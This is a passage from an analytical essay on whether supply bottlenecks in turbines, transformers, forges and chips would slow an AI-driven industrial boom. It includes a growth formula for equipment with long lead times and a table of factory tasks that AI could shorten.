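Binder's tables sort millions of products into about 400 industries, so a shortage of one product may not show up in its industry's average. For example, an industry might have 100 forges with equal output, only one of which has a press big enough for large reactor vessels. If the other 99 doubled their output and this one stayed the same, the industry would grow by 99%, but customers couldn't get any more vessels. The problem is worse for the transition, where bottlenecks matter most, because Binder had to cut the number of industries to 71 to make the calculation practical.

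A rough calculation suggests that factories could not make gas turbines fast enough to meet the electricity forecast with gas power alone. The United States uses about 500 gigawatts of electricity on average. Doubling that with gas-fired stations that run 90% of the time would take about 560 gigawatts of new capacity. If all of it were combined-cycle plant, gas turbines would provide about 370 gigawatts and steam turbines the rest. Building this over four years would take more than 90 gigawatts of gas turbines a year, but all the world's factories can make only an estimated 60 to 70.

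Solar panels could supply the electricity instead, but the country would need about 700 gigawatts of them a year, and the world now installs a little over 500. Getting half the electricity from gas and half from solar would take roughly 70% of the world's output of both gas turbines and solar panels. Existing power stations could also run for more hours. Doubling the electricity supply in four years is conceivable, but either manufacturers would have to expand early or other countries would have to go without.

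Manufacturers also need machines to expand. Equipment for a transformer factory takes two to four years to arrive, and turbine makers and forges compete for large machine tools. In the transition model, machinery makers solve this problem by doubling their own output within months. None of the manufacturers in the earlier sections has expanded nearly that fast, even during the turbine boom around 2000.

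In a growth model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, automation speeds up growth only gradually because of "weak links". Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the slowest ones limit total output even after machines have taken over most of the others. The slow tasks are those that people still do, and full automation would remove them. But missing parts can have the same effect, since a gas-fired station with 99% of its equipment produces nothing without its turbine rotor.

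Binder, a researcher writing online as djbinder, has answered a similar objection about advanced computer chips. Binder argued that chips are too small a share of all equipment to be the bottleneck, and that an industry can compensate for longer lead times by producing more. Binder added that this applies to an economy already arranged for fast growth, not to growth that starts with "the stuff around today". Binder was sceptical of a chip bottleneck in the transition too, but acknowledged that one could be "hidden within a larger sector" and planned to check.

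In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. A reader who reposted the interview commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is a fair criticism, because the tables show that the economy's factories could reproduce themselves quickly, but not whether the owners of a few specialised plants would expand in time.

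### The cost of late equipment in steady growth

A simplified example shows what compensating for long lead times would involve. Take the economy of machines from the beginning of this section, which grows at 0.8 a year without delays. Now suppose that a share s of its new equipment arrives L years after the economy has spent the resources to make it. The growth rate, g, then has to satisfy:

g × [(1 − s) + s × e^(gL)] = 0.8

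Here e is about 2.718, and e^(gL) is the factor by which the economy will have grown when the late equipment arrives. A buyer who orders turbines four years ahead has to order enough for that larger economy. The left side is the total spending on punctual and late equipment for each dollar of existing machines, and the right side is the output available to pay for it. Binder uses an equivalent equation for an economy in which everything is late. The table gives doubling times in years.

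| Share of equipment that is late | One year late | Two years late | Four years late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 1% | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 20% | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.64 |
| All | 1.41 | 1.84 | 2.56 |

If 5% of equipment arrives four years after it is ordered, output doubles in 1.23 years instead of 0.87. The economy grows more than ninefold in those four years, and the equipment has to be ordered for that larger economy, so this 5% takes up a third of all investment. Its makers hold orders worth about 15 years of their current output, but they can still deliver in four years because their factories also grow ninefold. In June 2026, GE Vernova held orders worth less than six years of output at its planned rate, but it expected to grow by only half by 2030.

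Even if all equipment arrived four years late, output would double in 2.56 years. That is growth of about 31% a year, just enough to meet Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth.

Any one component is likely to be a small share of total investment. American buyers ordered 51 gigawatts of heavy-duty turbines in 2025, which would cost about $31 billion at $600 per kilowatt. Binder puts American investment in buildings, equipment and housing at about 13% of GDP, or roughly $4 trillion a year, so turbines are less than 1% of it. According to the table, if 1% of equipment arrived four years late, the doubling time would lengthen by only about seven weeks. Binder's reply about chips applies well to turbines in steady growth, though their share would be larger in an economy that was building power stations as fast as it could.

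Long delays also reduce the benefit of better technology. If machines became twice as productive, so that the 0.8 in the formula became 1.6, an economy without delays would double in half the time. With a four-year delay on all equipment, the doubling time would fall by only about a quarter, from 2.56 years to 1.89.

### Why the formula does not describe the first years

The formula assumes that someone placed the right orders years ago and that the makers of late equipment have been growing as fast as everyone else, neither of which would be true when a boom started. Four years of steady growth with 5% of equipment late would raise output more than ninefold. But if nobody had ordered ahead and nothing could replace the missing parts, factories would have only the deliveries already planned for those four years. The late parts may be only 5% of the cost, but their absence could hold up much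 of the rest of the equipment.

A real boom would fall between these cases, partly because existing orders can change hands. Suppose AI-related projects start by buying a fifth of the world's new transformers, similar to data centres' share of Prolec GE's sales in 2025, and double their purchases every year. They would be buying the entire supply after 2.3 years, or after 4.6 years if their purchases doubled every two years. A new transformer factory takes two to three years to open, so outbidding other customers could just about meet AI projects' demand until new factories opened. However, governments might intervene before other customers were left with none.

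Buyers could also order before the boom. A company that expects AI to take over most industrial work in 2031 has a good reason to reserve turbines now, and some of today's reservations may have been made for that reason. If the boom came, speculative orders that look wasteful in a normal market would be among the most useful preparations for it.

Investors usually prefer to wait for evidence of returns before investing more. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how they might expand computing tenfold at a time, checking the returns after each step, because a thousandfold expansion all at once could waste a huge amount of money. Longer lead times make every step take longer. A turbine maker that takes two years to double its capacity, then watches its orders for a year before expanding again, can double only every three years. Large purchase commitments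 could remove the year of waiting, but not the two years of building.

### Which factory tasks AI could shorten

In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States describes more than three years of building and using image-recognition and language models in chip plants. The models' main purpose is to raise the yield of working chips by helping to find defects and trace their causes among thousands of production steps.

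One engineer expects much better AI to add little to the growth of chip output over the next two or three years. If AI systems did all office work at ten times human speed and capable robots were also available, output might grow by 8.4% to 9.1% a year instead of 7%. The most advanced chip-printing machines come from one company, ASML, and have lead times of 12 to 18 months. A batch of chips can take months to go through the factory, so engineers have to wait to learn whether a change worked. Simulations can't replace these trials yet, because a small change at one step may cause a defect hundreds of steps later.

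The engineer calls the growth estimate "ultimately a guess", and it is probably too low for a boom, because the 7% baseline partly reflects how many factories companies chose to build in an ordinary market. If AI made each new factory far more profitable, companies would build more. The claims about limits on testing are more convincing, because they come from daily work in the plant and describe limits that closely resemble those in a blade foundry.

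American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a transformer in mid-2025. If making it took 28 of those weeks, the order spent the other 100 in the queue. Halving the making time would save a buyer 14 weeks. By the queue formula, raising the factory's output by a fifth would save 17 weeks and also slow the growth of the queue for later buyers. AI would therefore help most by increasing the output of the slowest machine. The table lists the most promising tasks at the plants in the earlier sections.

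| Task | What AI could do | What would still take time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | adapt a proven transformer design to a new site | getting steel, copper and bushings |
| Scheduling | keep ovens, furnaces and test halls busy | drying, casting and heat treatment |
| Inspection | read X-ray and ultrasound images and trace the causes of scrap | making new parts to test a remedy |
| Supplier search | find factories with free production slots and compare their bids | audits and qualification tests |
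| Records | compare thousands of manufacturing files | repeating tests with missing or doubtful results |

*Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* suggests that research, design and coordination hold back complex equipment more than physical production does. Faster design would matter most if that is true. The claim fits transformers fairly well, since factories build few units of each design, but it fits reactor forgings badly, because a forge can use the same design for many vessels and still has to wait for its ingots to solidify.

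Better scheduling would bring smaller gains, but it could start quickly. If it cuts the idle time of a factory's drying oven from 15% to 5%, the oven can handle about 12% more transformers without new equipment. The best tenth of American manufacturing plants produce at least 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, according to Binder, who attributes about a third of such differences to management, research, computing and workers' education. If AI closed that part of the gap, an average plant's output might rise by around 15%. This would help a lot in a shortage, but it would happen only once, and a boom that doubled every year would outgrow it in about ten weeks.

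Using AI to search for suppliers could help individual buyers sooner than it helped the industry. An AI system could contact every transformer factory in the world, check its certificates and ask for its next free slot. This would be a good test of the broker Patrick Tarver's claim that utilities overlook available capacity. Total deliveries would rise if the search found unused slots; otherwise it would only change who gets the next transformer.

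Inspection and process control would probably help most at blade foundries, where less scrap means more good parts from the same furnaces. The Samsung engineer's work on chip defects addresses a similar problem. AI could also reduce the number of experiments a foundry needs. If each round of casting, inspection and adjustment takes a month, cutting the rounds from twelve to six would make the foundry ready half a year sooner.
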